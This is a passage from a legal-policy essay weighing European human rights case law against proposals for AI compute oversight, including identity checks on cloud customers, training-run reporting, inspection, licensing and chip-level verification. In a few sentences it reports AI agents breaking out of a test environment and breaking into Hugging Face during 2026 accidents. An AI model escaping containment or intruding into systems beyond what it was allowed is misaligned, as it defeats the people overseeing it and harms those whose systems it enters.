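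Judge Ranzoni, who dissented, thought the majority had underestimated what officials can learn from a name. Once they connect it with a phone number, they can attribute every call they know about to a person. He noted that the authorities had consulted around 35 million sets of data in 2015, and could do so for minor offences as well as serious ones. Vermeulen (2020) does not think the majority was wrong, but remarks that it relied on EU case law that suited its view.

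Identity checks on large cloud customers would be easier to defend than the German phone register in some ways. They would cover far fewer people, and hardly anyone needs thousands of chips to speak anonymously. A parliament could also allow access to the records only for investigations of catastrophic misuse, which would address part of Ranzoni's objection. But the checks would intrude more on a firm's affairs, because they would also cover the people who own or control it.

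The benefit might be small, though. Police who use a phone register usually start with a number and want the name behind it. An authority with a list of cloud customers has nothing to look up unless it also has a tip-off or a suspicious computation. A company that rents out machines worth millions of euros probably already knows who is paying for them. The law would mainly add a duty to verify the name, find the real owner behind a shell company and keep a record.

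In *Breyer*, the judges accepted public safety and the fight against crime as pressing social needs, and did not say that Germany had been obliged to register anybody. The German government therefore did not need a duty to protect life to win the case. Courts would probably uphold light identity checks for AI on the same basis. The duty might matter if the state also wanted to keep lasting records of how much computing power each customer uses, since these would reveal more than the records in *Breyer* did.

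### Reporting and the protection of company data

Measure (b) would mostly affect companies, and *Bernh Larsen*, the Norwegian tax case, used to suggest that companies could expect less protection than individuals. In that case, decided in 2013 by five votes to two, the Court gave Norway a wider margin of appreciation because the demand was aimed at companies. It also relied on how the inspectors had handled their copy of the server. When the companies complained, the tax office kept the copy in a sealed envelope until the courts had ruled, and the companies could have a representative present when officials opened it.

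The Grand Chamber revised part of this reasoning in 2025, in *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands*. Dutch investigators had tapped phone calls between companies in criminal cases, and prosecutors passed some of the recordings to the competition authority, which fined the companies for price-fixing. According to Ward (2025), the companies lost partly because the recordings concerned only their business and the Dutch courts had reviewed the transfer afterwards. But the Grand Chamber said that a state's margin should depend on the content and nature of the data, not on whether the applicant is a company, and that the minimum safeguards should in principle be the same for everyone.

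This makes little difference to measure (b). The size and date of a training run are business data, so the margin would still be wide. A developer could object more strongly if the authority published the developer's plans or passed them to a rival, but a duty of confidentiality would address that objection.

Reporting would also give officials the facts for the kind of investigation that *Greenpeace Nordic* requires for oil and gas, but it does not reduce the danger unless somebody acts on the reports. The experts' warning about the rubbish tip in Istanbul did not save the people living there, and it became evidence against the state. Similarly, if a government collected reports of training runs without the staff or powers to follow them up, a court could blame it more easily because it knew more, and the public would be no safer.

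### Inspecting what customers run

*Ships Waste* makes measure (c) harder to defend, at least where customers' machines hold personal data. If a cloud company objected to inspection of a server holding patient records, the government could no longer ask for a wider margin merely because a company brought the case. Ward points out that a company can now benefit from strong privacy protection when the data belong to a person's intimate sphere.

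The judgment also limits what officials may do with the material afterwards. The law must clearly define when one law enforcement authority may pass intercepted communications to another without the knowledge of the people concerned. It must also regulate how the recipient examines, stores and destroys them, and a court or other independent body must be able to review the transfer. A similar rule would probably apply if inspectors looking for dangerous AI found signs of tax evasion or illegal immigration on a customer's machine.

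Inspection may not work. Some cloud services let customers keep their data encrypted while the machines process it, so the provider cannot read it. Even an inspector who could read the code might not be able to tell whether a biological model was meant for a vaccine or a weapon. A parliament could forbid encryption to make inspection easier, but that would also expose the data of hospitals and law firms to thieves.

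Developers already do something similar with finished models. According to Mondaq, the Commission's first requests covered the monitoring of model use after release, among other subjects. A developer that looks for users who repeatedly ask for help with a pathogen is watching its customers, but on its own service and for a danger its own product creates. The state would still have to protect those users from abuse, since a company that reads people's questions to a chatbot may learn more about them than a phone company does.

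Routine inspection of everything that customers run would therefore probably fail, even if a court gave full weight to the duty to protect life. This conclusion does not extend to inspecting one customer's machines with a judge's permission and specific grounds for suspicion.

### Milder ways to lower the risk

Licensing would burden developers more than reporting does, but it would intrude much less on their customers' privacy. An authority could refuse permission to train or release a model until the developer had shown how it would contain the danger. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines and suggested to Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, that the country had no real system of prior approval for it. He replied that AI was much more like the internet, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial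 intelligence* (2026). He said regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the AI Security Institute works with large developers to test their models beforehand. The committee later recommended prior approval for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq.

Testing before release addresses the danger more directly than a count of calculations, because it measures what a model can do. It would catch a small model with a dangerous skill, which a computing threshold would miss. But it comes too late if thieves steal a model during training, or if agents break out of the test itself, as OpenAI's did in July.

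Audits of a developer's security could reduce both dangers. Incident reporting would let other developers learn from an accident, and the Joint Committee wants an oversight body to keep a public record of incidents. Neither audits nor incident reporting requires an official to see a customer's files. But incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor substitute for precautions if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

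Engineers may be able to make monitoring less intrusive. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of its training run, and an inspector could later check whether the snapshots matched the log. If trusted machines carried out the check, the inspector would learn whether the developer had obeyed a rule without learning how the model worked or what data it contained. The method would require special software on the chips and a reliable record of who owned them. It would not cover chips that companies had already hidden. A government could reasonably pay for trials of such methods before it asked for the power to read files.

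All of these alternatives share a weakness. A licensing authority, for example, can test and audit the developers that apply for a licence, but it also has to find the ones that do not. If the authority could not check compliance, licensing would protect people no better than Turkey's unenforced rules on waste sites did. This is the best argument that some monitoring of computing power is necessary. It supports requiring developers to report large runs, and perhaps requiring cloud companies to confirm that a customer who rents thousands of chips has filed a report. The argument does not extend to monitoring what everyone else does with computing power.

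A customer who objected to identity checks might say that the state should regulate developers instead. In the pandemic case, German judges answered a similar objection by saying that the alternative would only move the burden to other people. That answer is less persuasive here, because developers create much of the danger and profit from the activity. Asking them to do more is easier to justify than asking one group of people at risk of infection to make sacrifices for another.

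### The operator and its customers

The Court's judgments on dangerous activities mainly concern the people who run those activities. *Öneryıldız* did not require anyone to monitor the households whose waste went to the rubbish tip. For AI, the equivalent of the tip's operator is the company that trains a model, tests its agents or decides to release it.

The accidents of 2026 support the same conclusion. Everyone who needed to know who was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face already knew, so verifying the identity of cloud customers would not have kept those agents in their test environment. Inspecting that environment might have. According to Mondaq's summary, the Joint Committee also found that existing law does not impose duties on those best able to deal with risks at their source. The UK's Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, and private companies do nearly all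 AI development, so Parliament would have to create those duties.

But some dangers come from customers, as the advertisement in *K.U.* did. If a terrorist group rented machines to adapt an open model, supervising the model's original developer would not help, and the cloud company might be the only business able to notice.

EU law on the chemicals used to make bombs shows how a state can deal with that kind of danger. Shops may not sell the most dangerous ones to members of the public who lack a licence, and they must check the identity of professional buyers. They must also report suspicious purchases within 24 hours, but officials do not search every buyer's property.
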